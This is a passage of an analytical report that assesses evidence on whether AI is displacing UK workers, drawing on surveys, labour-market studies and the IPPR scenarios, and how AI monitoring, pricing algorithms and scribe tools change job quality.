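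King's finding of 22% of employers can't be used to confirm the 4% of workers, because King's combined redundancies with reduced hiring. A business that left one post unfilled counts the same as one that dismissed 500 people. The 22% is also almost certainly too high as a share of all British businesses, since most are small and the figure is much closer to the result for large employers than to the result for small ones. King's describes how it weighted its three samples of individuals but mentions no weighting for employers.

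Overall redundancy figures suggest that reduced hiring accounts for much of King's 22%. The Work Foundation, a research centre, found that 12% of employers had made redundancies for any reason in the past year, according to Lancaster University's *Public concern over employment and AI is rising*. Among the same firms over the same period, the share making redundancies because of AI can't exceed the share making them for any reason. However, King's set no one-year limit and probably reached larger firms, both of which would raise its figure.

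More important, King's 22% is a share of employers, not of jobs. The share of all jobs lost to AI is the share of workers whose employers cut jobs because of it, multiplied by the average share of jobs those employers cut. If the employers in King's 22% had 22% of all workers and each cut 3% of its jobs, 0.7% of all jobs would be lost (0.22 × 0.03). To reach 4%, they would have had to cut an average of 18% of their jobs, which is hard to reconcile with Britain's low redundancy figures.

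King's did not report how large the cuts were, but a survey for the CIPD, the professional body for human resources, asked how large employers expected cuts to be. *Labour Market Outlook* (Cockett, 2025) reported that 17% of employers expected AI to reduce their headcount over the following 12 months. The polling company YouGov surveyed 2,019 senior HR professionals and decision-makers online between 19 September and 14 October 2025, weeks before Organise's survey. Of the employers expecting a reduction, 36% put it at 1–5% of staff, 27% at 6–10%, 17% at 11–15%, 7% at 16–20% and 2% at more than 20%, while 11% did not know.

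If we take the middle of each band, and 25% for the highest, the average expected cut is about 8%. Whether we can fairly multiply this by 17% depends on how the CIPD weighted its sample, and its descriptions differ. Cockett calls the results representative of UK employment, while the CIPD press release calls them representative of all UK employers. These claims are very different because large organisations are a tiny minority of employers but employ a great many of the workers.

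The results suggest that Cockett's description is right. Among private firms, 26% of large ones and 7% of small and medium-sized ones expected AI to reduce headcount, and the private-sector total was 17%. That is possible only if large firms account for about half the weighting. In a simple count of businesses, the total would have been close to 7%. The 17% is therefore a rough estimate of the share of workers whose employers expected cuts, and 0.17 × 0.08 gives 1.4% of jobs.

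This is a much more useful comparison for Organise's 4% than the headline 17%, but it is a forecast for the year after the survey, and employers may plan to make the cuts by not replacing people who leave. It also ignores the 6% of employers who expected AI to increase their headcount. The ONS provisionally estimates that the number of payrolled employees fell by only 0.5% in the year to August 2026, which is roughly the year the forecast covered. That is a net change from all causes, so hiring elsewhere could have offset larger cuts. The small fall is only a reason to suspect that employers expected more from AI than they got.

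By autumn 2026, more employers expected cuts. CIPD's *Labour Market Outlook* (2026) reports that 25% of employers using AI expected it to reduce headcount over the next year. The 17% from 2025 is not directly comparable, because it included employers that did not use AI and left out those that did not know whether their staff used it.

| Employers expecting AI to reduce headcount | Autumn 2025 | Autumn 2026 |
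| --- | --- | --- |
| Of all employers | about 16% | 21% |
| Of employers that know AI is in use | about 21% | 25% |

The table's 2025 figures are converted from the published 17%, using the shares of employers that did not use AI or did not know. On either basis the rise is 4 or 5 points, not 8. Most employers (61%) still expected AI to make no difference to headcount in the next year, but among those that had integrated AI deeply into their work, 44% expected it to reduce headcount and 17% expected it to create jobs. If more employers reach that stage, the overall figure could rise quickly.

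The results also depend on who is asked. The accounting firm Deloitte found in October 2026 that 52% of chief financial officers expected AI to reduce headcount, according to The Straits Times' *AI to cut headcount at more than half of British firms* (2026). Deloitte's respondents work for large businesses, which are also the most likely to expect cuts in the CIPD's surveys. Finance chiefs may also expect savings from posts that HR managers expect to have to fill. Both figures are predictions and don't measure how many people have lost a job.

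### What workers report elsewhere

The best comparison would be another survey that asked workers whether they had personally lost a job to AI, but the large British surveys from 2026 mostly cover people's fears. King's surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,000 adults. Among those in work, 38% were worried about AI replacing their own job, including 16% who were very worried, and 55% were not worried. King's reported no figure for people who had already lost a job.

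The ONS asked a similar question in June 2026, and about one in three adults thought AI could put their job at risk, according to the Work Foundation's summary. Neither result tests the 4%, because both measure perceived risk rather than reported job loss. A worried worker may keep the job for decades, and someone who lost a job to AI last year may feel safe in the next one. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the 4% as the first of the 38% to lose their jobs and expect the other 34% to follow.

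The King's results do help in judging how far general pessimism about AI affects what people say about themselves. While 69% of workers were worried about the economic effects of AI job losses, only 38% were worried about their own job. People evidently distinguish between what they think is happening in the country and what is happening to them. That counts slightly in favour of Organise's question, which was about the respondent's own job. But people who have just lost a job are probably less detached about the cause than people who still have one.

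The public and employers also disagree about whether AI is currently mainly replacing workers or assisting them. In the King's survey, 32% of the public said replacing and 24% said assisting, compared with 12% and 56% of employers. Each group has a limited view and an interest in the answer, so the truth need not lie halfway between them. The gap is a good reason not to treat either group's account of why jobs disappeared as a measurement.

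### What the 4% is good for

The figure is reasonable evidence that by late 2025 some British workers believed they had already lost a job because of AI. A fifth of the employers in the King's survey say they have cut roles or hiring because of AI, so at least some of those workers are probably right. This is reason to doubt that displacement lies entirely in the future.

Multiplying the survey's 4% by the UK workforce gives 1.4 million recent job losses to AI, which is extremely unlikely given the redundancy figures. A share below 1% looks much more plausible for employees made redundant, with an unknown number of freelancers on top. Anyone who used 4% to estimate how many displaced workers IPPR's proposed levy would have to support today could overestimate the number several times over.

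Organise could follow up with the 80 or so people who said AI had cost them a job. It could ask when they lost the job, whether they were employees or freelancers, what reason the employer or client gave, and who or what does the work now. Their accounts would show how many of the losses look like replacement by AI and how many look like ordinary cuts blamed on AI, though they would not produce a national percentage.

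Repeating the question would also help. If Organise recruited people in the same way and the figure rose from 4% to 8%, both surveys would share some of the same bias, so the increase would be more informative than either figure alone. However, growing publicity about AI could still raise the figure by leading more people to blame AI for the same kinds of job loss.

The Labour Force Survey is the obvious source for a national estimate. It sampled about 81,000 people in April to June 2026, and its interviewers already ask about redundancy in the past three months. They could also ask what reason the employer gave and whether software now does the work. The answers would still depend on what workers know, but they would cover a fixed period and come from a much better sample. King's could do something similar sooner by putting Organise's question to the 2,000 adults in the next wave of its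 tracker.

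## Whether AI is replacing workers in the UK

Workers can be wrong about why they lost a job, and nobody can survey the people a firm decided not to hire. Economists have mostly looked instead at whether employment has fallen further in jobs where AI can do more of the work. Employment doesn't have to fall further in those jobs, because an employer can automate part of a job and still need someone for the rest.

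### From an automated task to a lost job

Egan (2026), in *Generative AI*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, treats each job as a set of tasks. AI can automate some of them, make workers faster at others and create new ones, such as fitting AI tools into a company's systems. A job's exposure is only a count of the tasks AI could affect, and whether the job survives depends on several other things.

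One factor is the number of core tasks in a job. Suppose AI takes over tasks that fill ten hours of a 40-hour week. An employer with four people in that job could keep three and share the remaining work among them, but an employer with only one would still need that person for the other 30 hours. If the job had only one task and AI took it over, there would be no work left to share.

The tasks left to people can also become more valuable. Bouke Klein Teeselink, an economist at King's College London, told Singh (2026), in *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work*, that AI now writes all his code and he only checks it. He expects demand to grow for people who can find mistakes in AI-written code, because there will be much more of it. But he also said he may no longer need a research assistant to write code.

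AI's effect on an occupation depends on which tasks it takes over, as well as how many. Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey analysed hundreds of millions of job postings in 39 countries. Postings fell by an average of 6.1% in occupations with many exposed tasks, according to King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026). Klein Teeselink told Singh that if AI does the easy parts of a job, the job gets harder, fewer people are qualified for it and pay may rise. If AI does the hard parts, more people can do the job and pay should fall. He and Carey have early evidence that pay follows this pattern.

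The last question is how much more customers buy when the price falls, which economists call the elasticity of demand. For example, two firms might each have 100 staff working 40 hours a week. One runs payrolls for other companies and the other designs interiors. An order takes ten hours of work at either firm, so each completes 400 a week. Both adopt an AI tool that cuts the time to eight hours and pass the saving on to customers.

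| | Payroll firm | Interior design firm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Orders a week before AI | 400 | 400 |
| Orders a week after the price cut | 420 | 600 |
| Hours of work needed, at 8 per order | 3,360 | 4,800 |
| Staff needed | 84 | 120 |

Companies run their payroll once a month however cheap it gets, so the payroll firm gains few orders and cuts 16 jobs. Many people would like an interior designer but can't afford one, so lower prices bring the design firm enough new customers that it hires 20 more people. Either firm needs 500 orders a week, 25% more than before, to keep all its staff.

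Winning 25% more business is hard. If wages make up 60% of a firm's costs, a 20% saving in labour lowers the price by just 12%, and that cut has to attract all the extra business. If the firm keeps the saving as profit, the price doesn't fall, orders stay at 400 and 80 people can do the work. The design firm's new customers may also have left a rival that then cuts staff, so growth at firms that use AI doesn't show that AI creates jobs overall.

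Klein Teeselink says economists know little about which jobs have elastic demand. Economists could therefore know exactly which tasks AI can do and still not know how many people will lose their jobs.

### Eight million jobs, or none

IPPR's 2026 press release estimates that AI could eventually displace up to eight million UK jobs. It gives no source for the estimate, but the number matches the worst case in a model IPPR published in March 2024. *The Consequences Of Inaction On AI-Driven Job Loss Are Coming Into View* (Powell, 2026) describes IPPR's analysis as a set of scenarios "ranging from eight million UK jobs lost to no jobs lost at all", but the press release mentions only the eight million figure.

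Jung and Srinivasa Desikan (2024), in *Transformed by AI*, broke British jobs down into 22,000 tasks. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4 whether a person using GPT-4 or a similar model could do each task at least 50% faster. They did this once for the AI available at the time and once for "integrated" AI, which can use a company's databases and take actions such as placing orders. By this measure, 11% of tasks were exposed to existing AI and 59% to integrated AI.

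Jung and Srinivasa Desikan checked a sample of the AI model's answers about what AI can do, which makes the method less circular. They agreed with 87% of the sampled answers about existing AI but only 76% of those about integrated AI, and the eight million figure is based on the latter.

They then worked out what would happen to jobs and output under three sets of assumptions.

| Scenario | Existing AI (2024) | Integrated AI |
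| --- | --- | --- |
| Full augmentation | No jobs lost, output up £92bn (4% of GDP) | No jobs lost, output up £305bn (13.4%) |
| Central | 545,000 jobs lost, output up £64bn (3.1%) | 4.4 million jobs lost, output up £144bn (6.3%) |
| Full displacement | 1.5 million jobs lost, no extra output | 7.9 million jobs lost, no extra output |

One of the percentages looks like a slip, since £64bn would be about 2.8% of an economy of the size the other figures imply.

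The worst case assumes that demand doesn't grow when costs fall, that firms use AI wherever they can, and that nobody who loses a job finds another. The best case assumes that customers buy everything the more productive workers can make. The central case treats jobs with more than 40% of their tasks exposed to AI as in the worst case and the rest as in the best case, so a job at 41% loses workers while a job at 39% loses none.

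The model can't be used to predict whether AI will destroy eight million jobs or none, because the result depends on what Jung and Srinivasa Desikan assumed about demand. They wrote that the scenarios were not predictions and called the worst case "extreme, merely for illustrative purposes". Despite its alarming title, their press release, IPPR's *Up to 8 million UK jobs at risk from AI* (2024), set out all six scenarios, but by 2026 the other five were no longer mentioned.

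Evans says more gently that up to eight million jobs could be "exposed" if AI's capabilities develop significantly, but this doesn't fit the 2024 model either. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan found that two-thirds of all jobs, more than 20 million, were highly exposed to integrated AI. Their scenario for the eight million also assumed that firms would make deeper use of existing AI, not that AI would become more capable. "Displaced" is the right word for the eight million if readers are told it is the worst case.

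The model had no timetable, so it can't be judged right or wrong, but some parts of it now look more accurate than others. The technology has arrived. Powell describes AI agents that browse the web, send emails, edit files and book meetings, which is close to what the 2024 report meant by integrated AI. But AI is not yet used everywhere. The UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026) reported that about one in five firms used AI or planned to, and that in firms that had adopted it, fewer than a third of employees used it.

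Jung and Srinivasa Desikan also expected firms to respond by hiring fewer people, especially at entry level, before they laid anyone off. Later research mostly supports this. They also predicted that AI would hurt low- and middle-paid office jobs first, but the main British study since then found the effects in well-paid work.

### The King's College London study

That study is also by Klein Teeselink. According to PoliticsHome, he used millions of job postings and LinkedIn profiles from 2021 to 2025. Serôdio writes in *How the WFH factor complicates the AI jobs story* that the employment data covers 75 million spells, each being one person's time in one job.

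Klein Teeselink used existing ratings of which tasks AI can do in half the time to score each occupation's exposure to AI. He averaged these scores across each firm's workers, then compared more and less exposed firms before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. He told Singh that the two groups had moved together until then and gradually separated afterwards. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the groups would have kept moving together if ChatGPT had not been released.

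Employment at firms highly exposed to AI fell by 4.5% relative to less exposed ones, and junior posts fell by 5.8%. Egan reports that these firms also became about 16 percentage points less likely to post new vacancies. Pay also fell in exposed firms and exposed occupations. Nearly all of the effects were in high-wage industries and occupations. In low-wage ones, the level of exposure made no visible difference.

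The 4.5% is a gap between two groups of firms, so it doesn't show that any firm shrank. The gap would be the same if less exposed firms had grown by 5% and highly exposed ones by 0.3%. Serôdio describes the 4.5% as the fall at "maximally exposed" firms 18 months after ChatGPT's release. If that is right, the fall would be smaller at a firm with merely above-average exposure.

"Junior" probably covers many more workers than graduates in their first jobs. If senior employment had not changed, a 5.8% fall in junior posts would produce a 4.5% fall overall only if juniors made up 78% of the workforce, though separate estimates need not fit together exactly.

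Job postings followed a different pattern from employment. The government's review cites a December 2025 version of the paper, in which postings fell by 3.9% for each standard deviation of exposure to AI (the typical distance of an occupation from the average). The gap became statistically significant about seven months after ChatGPT's release and then widened. But postings had returned to their original levels after around 20 months, which would not normally happen if AI had permanently replaced workers.

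Klein Teeselink doesn't claim to have shown that AI is replacing workers. He told Singh that the results "could all just reflect uncertainty", with firms holding off on hiring because they don't know whether they will need the people in a few years. AI would still be the reason applicants weren't hired, but the firms would not have automated anything, and they might start hiring again once they knew more.

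Other British data show a similar gap but don't establish its cause. Egan found that new online vacancies in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI had dropped by almost 40% since mid-2022, more than twice the fall in the least exposed fifth. He also cites Henseke and colleagues, who estimated that by mid-2025 postings in exposed occupations were 5.5% below the level expected from earlier trends. Neither result shows the recovery seen in the King's data, and Egan warns that exposed jobs may simply be more sensitive to a slowing economy.

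*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used US payroll records and found a 16% relative fall in employment for workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. Employment of experienced workers held steady. The falls were mainly in occupations where AI automates work rather than assisting with it, as we would expect if AI were replacing people.

### Remote work, interest rates and wage costs

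All of these results depend on exposure, and most of the jobs most exposed to AI are office jobs that people can do from home. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, think remote work explains much of the fall in junior hiring. A manager can't supervise or teach a new graduate as easily over video calls, so firms with remote teams have a reason to prefer people who already know the job.

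Lambert and Schindler used records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the US, the UK, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI and by suitability for remote work, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean the same order. Taken separately, each factor predicted a fall of around 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025 for a two-standard-deviation difference in that factor. When they included both in the same calculation, the remote-work effect remained but the AI effect shrank sharply, often becoming indistinguishable from zero.

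They also found that firms that advertised remote or hybrid work in 2021 and 2022 went on to hire a smaller share of juniors than other firms whose mix of occupations made them equally likely to offer it.

This seriously challenges the AI explanation, but it has gaps. Lambert and Schindler tested actual adoption of remote work but only potential exposure to AI, which favours remote work as the explanation if exposure poorly predicts which firms use AI. They also studied the junior share of hiring. That share wouldn't change at a firm that used AI to replace junior and senior staff in equal proportion, so their result doesn't explain the 4.5% fall in total employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that their American result still holds when they exclude occupations suited to remote work. Lambert and Schindler accept that their findings don't rule out strong effects of AI on the labour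 market.

Weak demand is another possible explanation. Serôdio asks why a weaker economy or higher interest rates would hurt exposed occupations more than others. One answer, which the government's review takes from American research by the Yale Budget Lab, is that information, finance and professional services are both sensitive to interest rates and highly exposed to AI. Rates began to rise in early 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and the timing of the fall in vacancies fits this. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) summarises work by Iscenko and Millet, who found that postings in highly exposed occupations peaked in spring 2022 and that junior and senior postings then fell roughly in parallel.

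Employment costs explain young people's job losses outside offices better than AI does. Serôdio finds that employment among people aged 16 to 24 fell most steeply in transport, retail, hospitality and communications, which by his account have low exposure to AI. He points to the rising minimum wage for young workers and to new employment protections that make it more expensive to hire someone unproven. According to the government's review, hospitality alone accounted for 53% of UK job losses between October 2024 and August 2025. AI is very unlikely to be the main reason for these losses. However, employment costs in these sectors don't explain why vacancies fell faster for analysts than for electricians.

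Data on which firms use AI would help to separate these causes, but the few studies with such data disagree. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of AI use to official employment records and found no measurable effect on earnings or hours. In the US, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger identified firms that had adopted AI by their job adverts for staff to integrate it, and found that junior employment at those firms fell by 9% within six quarters, mostly through slower hiring. The results may differ partly because a firm that recruits people to integrate AI probably uses it more extensively than one whose staff use a chatbot.

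### What has happened to jobs overall

Employment in British occupations exposed to AI has risen, when it should be falling if AI were replacing workers on a large scale. In *Are we worrying about the wrong workers?*, Serôdio used official survey data up to March 2026 to compare occupations near the top of the exposure ranking (the 90th percentile) with those near the bottom (the 10th). Employment in the more exposed occupations had grown between 1.7% and 6.1% faster since ChatGPT's launch, depending on the measure of exposure.

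Programmers are a useful test because AI has changed their work so much. Their employment was below its peak just after ChatGPT's launch but above its 2004–2019 trend, and full-time coding jobs rose by 18,000 in the latest year. Since early 2021, the number of cyber security roles had roughly tripled, while the number of web designers had fallen.

These figures rule out a collapse, but not a smaller loss. Serôdio notes that exposed occupations were already growing faster before ChatGPT. If they had been on course to grow 10% faster but grew only 5% faster, there could be many fewer jobs than there would have been without AI, even though the total kept rising. He concludes that the data can't reliably show whether AI has had a significant effect on job creation. Serôdio was writing for the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, and uses the same figures to argue for making it easier to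 build things in Britain, so he, like IPPR, has a policy to promote.

The pay evidence has a similar problem. TechRound reports that the Centre, using data on 412 occupations, found slower wage growth in more exposed jobs since 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT was released. Klein Teeselink says pay in his two groups moved together before the release, but his data start in 2021 and may miss part of the longer trend. This makes his pay result harder to attribute to AI.

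Surveys of firms give very different estimates of AI's effect on UK jobs. Morgan Stanley found that British companies reported net job losses of 8% over 12 months because of AI, twice the international average, according to Carrier Management (2026). Serôdio cites a representative survey of firms in four countries that put the UK effect at −0.14% over three years. Much of the gap arises because Morgan Stanley questioned only firms that had used AI for at least a year, in five industries exposed to it. If such firms employed 5% of British workers, an 8% loss would amount to 0.4% of all jobs, which is much closer to 0.14% but still well above it.

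Job cuts were also rare in the official business survey that Egan cites. About 23% of firms used AI, and 4% of those had reduced their workforce because of it, or roughly 1% of all firms. In London, where Klein Teeselink found the largest effects, the Greater London Authority's *London's workforce exposure to generative artificial intelligence* reports limited evidence that headcount has changed, but signs of weaker demand for some administrative roles exposed to AI.

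The King's study could be right without the job losses being visible nationally. As a rough calculation, if highly exposed firms employed a quarter of British workers and each had 4.5% fewer staff than it would have had without AI, about 390,000 jobs would be missing, or 1.1% of the total. The net loss would be smaller because some of those workers would have found jobs at less exposed firms. A shortfall of that size would be hard to spot in occupations that were already growing.

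On this evidence, AI has probably reduced hiring in some well-paid office occupations, though the effect could be very small after accounting for remote work and interest rates. Nobody has shown that it has replaced British workers on a large scale. Most of the data stop in 2025 or early 2026, so they mainly cover workplaces where people used chatbots and provide little evidence about agents that can finish a day's work on their own.

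### Freelancers in translation and creative work

Most of these figures, including the redundancy count, miss freelancers who lose work. An illustrator who loses half their commissions still counts as self-employed. Freelancers also have no notice period, so clients can replace them as soon as the technology is good enough.

Some were in the most exposed occupations from the start. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan estimated that the AI of 2024 could already speed up 65% of the tasks of authors, writers and translators, which made theirs one of the five most exposed occupations.

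Online freelance marketplaces provide some of the clearest evidence because they record each job a client posts. Researchers using these records have found that demand for skills AI can substitute for, such as writing and translation, fell by 20% to 50% after ChatGPT's release, while demand for machine-learning programming held steady or grew. The records show what clients did, so they don't rely on workers' guesses about why they lost work. But the marketplaces are international and deal mostly in short, standard jobs. A British literary translator with a long-standing publisher may have had a very different experience from someone who translates product descriptions for strangers.

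Freelancers' reports to Organise that AI had taken their work also suggest that AI is replacing some workers, but they can't show how common this is. A better survey would start from a list of people who worked in these occupations before ChatGPT was released, include those who have since left, and ask how many commissions they received and how much each one paid.

Translation also shows the limits of the argument that rising demand will protect jobs. Klein Teeselink expects the amount of translation to increase enormously as it gets cheaper, yet says he would be quite worried if he were a translator. In the earlier example, AI saved two hours out of ten, and 25% more orders were enough to protect every job. If AI saved nine hours out of ten, the firm would need ten times as many orders, because AI would also do almost all of the work on the new ones.

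Klein Teeselink thinks many translators will move into checking whether a text suits another culture, for example whether an advertisement would offend Hungarians. This is skilled work, and AI makes it more necessary. It is unknown whether it will support as many jobs as translation did. A translator who now corrects machine output for a lower fee would still count as employed.

### Evans's later judgement

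Evans seems to read the national evidence similarly. In the article he wrote after the report, he attributes the recent rise in unemployment to global economic uncertainty and rising business costs. He argues against the idea of a "jobs apocalypse", saying the macroeconomic evidence doesn't support the claim that AI is replacing people en masse.

The press release for his own report has a very different tone. In its first bullet point, workers report that AI is "outright taking their jobs", and the worst-case figure of eight million appears a few paragraphs later. A journalist who read only the release could reasonably have concluded that IPPR had measured mass displacement already under way.

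The release doesn't strictly contradict Evans's article, because it reports what workers said and what could eventually happen, while his article is about current economic evidence. But he had most of the relevant evidence when the release came out. The government's review and Egan's post had both appeared that January and found little or no effect on total employment. IPPR could have included his caution in the release but chose a more frightening message.

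IPPR's argument may even be stronger if large-scale displacement is still to come, because ministers then have time to prepare for it. Powell notes that the disruption could be well under way by the time reliable data on job losses arrive, and that governments take years to change taxes and laws. Evans adds that AI is already changing the work of people who still have their jobs, which gives ministers a reason to act that doesn't depend on forecasts of job losses.

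## How AI makes jobs worse or better

Many more people use AI at work, or are managed with it, than have lost a job to it. IPPR calls the good effects on their work "augmentation" and the bad effects "degradation". Which effect workers experience seems to depend a lot on whether they use the AI themselves or their employer uses it to manage them.

### Monitoring

Algorithmic management is software, with or without AI, that allocates, monitors, evaluates or pays for work in place of a human manager. *AI and work*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, reports that 90% of American managers said their firms provided at least one such tool, compared with 76% to 81% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain. Of the 15 tools in the survey, 76% of American managers reported at least ten, while European firms most often had between three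 and five. The OECD gives no figure for Britain, but British firms are probably not far behind French ones.

Monitoring tools record what workers do and compare it with a target or with what their colleagues do. A Morrisons shop worker told Organise that the supermarket had announced an AI system to track how long staff take to do everything. The worker called the system flawed and predicted that it would drive away even the most loyal staff. This is one person's view, but a system that times shelf-stacking could count five minutes spent helping a customer as wasted, and staff who know this may stop helping customers.

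In 2022, the OECD surveyed workers in finance and manufacturing in seven countries, including the UK. Most of those who reported AI-related data collection at work were worried about it.

| Effect or worry reported | Finance | Manufacturing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More pressure to perform | 62% | 56% |
| Loss of privacy | 62% | 51% |
| Employer collecting too much data | 58% | 54% |
| Biased decisions based on the data | 58% | 51% |

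These percentages cover only workers who reported some data collection, so they don't show how common the worries are among all workers. They also measure how people feel, which is only part of job quality. Morrisons knows how many people leave each shop, so it could easily test its worker's prediction by comparing the numbers before and after the system arrives.

### Scheduling, task allocation and pay

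A scheduling program takes a list of tasks, the staff available and a goal, such as the lowest total mileage or the most visits per shift, and searches for the schedule that best meets that goal. It does not account for anything left out of the goal, such as whether a nurse gets lunch or sees the same patients each week.

The community nurse who told Organise about shifts with more than 60 miles of travel may have been describing a program like this. At an average of 25 miles an hour, 60 miles takes almost two and a half hours, or nearly a third of an eight-hour shift. But the nurse didn't say how far staff drove before the change, and in a rural area they may have driven just as far. Mileage claims from before and after would show whether the distances grew.

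In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) made that kind of comparison for Uber drivers. They analysed Uber's records of 1.5 million trips by 258 UK drivers between 2016 and 2024. They worked with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps gig workers use their legal right to a copy of their data.

Uber used to set fares by distance and time and keep a fixed percentage, first 20% and later 25%. In early 2023, it introduced "dynamic" pricing in London. The passenger's price and the driver's fee now vary independently with place, time, the chance of a cancellation and other factors Uber doesn't disclose. Drivers can't see what the passenger paid, and Uber bars them from asking.

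After the change, drivers' hourly income before costs fell from over £22 to just over £19, according to the TUC's summary of the research, while Uber's commission rose from about 25% to 29%. The higher commission alone would have cut drivers' income by about 5%, because they kept 71p of each pound in fares instead of 75p, but their hourly income fell by about 14%. The fares that drivers brought in per hour must therefore have fallen by around 9%, even though passengers were paying more for each trip.

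Binns and colleagues found that drivers spent more time waiting between trips, which would explain this if the hourly figures include waiting. Uber pays from the moment a driver sets off to collect a passenger, so it pays nothing for waiting time. If it signs up more drivers, passengers get a car sooner and each driver gets fewer trips. In 2021, the Supreme Court upheld a ruling that time spent logged in and available counts as working time, but Binns and colleagues report that Uber still doesn't pay for it.

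Most drivers earned less per hour under the new system, though a small number earned more. Drivers also found it harder to predict their pay, because past trips of the same length at the same time of day were no longer a good guide.

This is much better evidence than an opinion survey because it doesn't depend on drivers' memories or their theories about what went wrong. But the drivers volunteered through an organisation that campaigns for gig workers, so they may not be typical. More seriously, the study compares one period with another, and demand for rides or the number of drivers could have changed for other reasons. Comparing London with places that still had the old prices would help separate the algorithm's effect from other changes in 2023. Responding to press reports of very high commissions, an Uber spokesman said the company's share had "remained stable for many years".

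Uber drivers might not have ticked "AI is making my job worse" if Organise had asked them. Many would probably have blamed Uber, and some may not think of a pricing formula as AI. Organise's 21% figure could therefore exclude some of the clearest cases of software making jobs worse.

### A faster pace and wider duties

AI can also make work more intense even when it isn't used to manage workers. Xingqi Maggie Ye and Aruna Ranganathan of the University of California, Berkeley, studied a US technology company with 200 employees, where staff had broad access to generative AI. Ye regularly watched people work and sat in on meetings there over eight months in 2025, and did more than 40 interviews.

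In an interview with Laura Counts for the university, Ye described three changes. People took on tasks that someone else would once have done, or that nobody would have attempted. They worked during what used to be breaks, sending prompts over lunch or in the evening when an idea came to them. They also ran several pieces of work at once, such as reviewing code while AI agents worked on something else. In a passage quoted in FlowingData's *Less focused work with AI* (2026), Ye and Ranganathan write that having a "partner" gave people a feeling of momentum, but that they were in fact constantly switching attention and frequently checking AI's output.

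Employees often did all this without being asked. Ye worries that managers then get used to the extra output, so work that people first did out of enthusiasm becomes expected, and they have to speed up again to impress anyone. In *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) recognised the effect from his own work and called the productivity boost "exhausting".

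A study of one company can show how intensification happens, but not how often. The study had no similar company without AI for comparison. Technology workers are also unusually free to decide what to do next and unusually keen to try new tools. Ye and Ranganathan published these findings while they were still working on the research.

There are signs of the same pattern in Britain. In an eight-country survey reported in the Irish Examiner's *Ireland tops the table of eight countries for AI adoption*, UK workers were the most likely to put the time AI saved them into other tasks and projects, at 45% compared with 21% in Japan. Across the eight countries, more than 80% of workers said they saved at least an hour a day. Extra projects may be more interesting than the work they replace, so this doesn't necessarily make jobs worse. But when workers spend a saved hour on another task for the same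 pay, the employer gets more work without paying more for it.

A faster pace is easier to bear for people who control their own work. In the OECD's 2022 survey, 75% of workers in finance and 77% in manufacturing said AI had increased the pace of their work, but they also had more control over the order of their tasks, according to the technology news site DIGIT. The community nurse lost that control when the software took over decisions about which patients to visit and when.

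Ye was most surprised by how differently people talked about using AI and about their work overall. While prompting and experimenting, they talked about momentum. When they reflected on their work as a whole, they sometimes said they felt busier, more stretched and less able to switch off. If Organise had surveyed them, the same person could have ticked "AI already helps me at work" one day and "AI is making my job worse" another.

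### Losing skill and judgement

When AI does a task, the worker gets less practice at it. The TUC reports that in a test by the AI company Anthropic, coders who used AI assistance were no more productive than coders who didn't, and showed 17% less mastery of the skill. The result is more believable because Anthropic sells AI coding tools and had no commercial reason to want it.

The TUC also cites a finding by the research organisation METR that experienced software developers took 19% longer with AI than without it. They used tools from early 2025, and coding agents have improved so much since then that the result is a poor guide to productivity now. The finding on skill should stay relevant for longer, and better tools could make the problem worse by leaving people even less to practise on.

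Losing a skill often won't matter if AI can do the task reliably. But somebody still has to notice when AI gets it wrong, and people who never learned to do the work themselves will find that harder. Pay is at risk too, if Klein Teeselink is right that it falls when AI takes over the hard parts of a job.

Workers can also keep their expertise but lose the right to use it. People in health, education, research and technology told Organise that employers were sidelining their expertise and handing decisions to algorithms that management controlled. The survey does not measure how common this is. One way to measure it would be to count how often staff overrule a system's recommendations and record whether managers penalise them for it. If staff never overrule the system, it could be because its recommendations are very good or because they have learned not to challenge them.

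### Checking AI's work

Social work is the best-documented British case of AI making the same job both better and worse. AI transcription tools can summarise meetings and draft care plans and statutory assessments. By early 2025, 85 local authorities were using one of these tools, according to Government Transformation's *Ada Lovelace Institute urges caution over AI scribe use in social care*.

Researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, interviewed 39 social workers from 17 local authorities who had used AI tools, DIGIT reported. Many said the tools saved time. According to a summary in Information for Practice, *Social workers fully accountable for use of AI tools* (2026), the tools also improved their relationships with clients and their work-life balance. In *Scribe and prejudice?* (2026), written for the institute, Imogen Parker accepts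 that the tools could give social workers considerably more time with the people in their care, but warns that failing to review the output properly could have serious consequences.

The AI tools sometimes generate false statements, and one in a child's case record could affect a decision about where the child lives. The social worker is fully accountable for such an error, while the council benefits from the time the tools save.

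Most councils' evaluations focused on productivity, such as time saved on paperwork or the number of cases staff handled. This can make the tools look better than they are. Suppose AI cuts the time a social worker spends writing up a visit from an hour to 25 minutes of checking. The saving is 35 minutes, but an evaluation that ignored the checking would record an hour. Over five visits a week, the social worker saves nearly three hours. If the council then adds a case that takes three hours, the week is as full as before and the social worker is responsible for one more family. The council would count this as a success because staff are handling more cases.

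Checking AI's output also takes up time in other jobs. In a June 2026 European Central Bank survey of eurozone workers, 56% of those who used AI at work said they completed more work, and 47% said the quality was better. Those who reported no increase in output most often blamed the time needed to check and correct AI's results, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Eurozone workers see AI gains but fear job losses*. An NHS England manager told Organise that AI helped to find possible solutions faster but that its accuracy was a concern.

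The burden of checking AI output is hard to measure because people vary in how carefully they check. A social worker who skims the AI's notes saves more time than one who compares them with the recording, and will look more productive until a missed error causes a problem.

### How AI improves jobs

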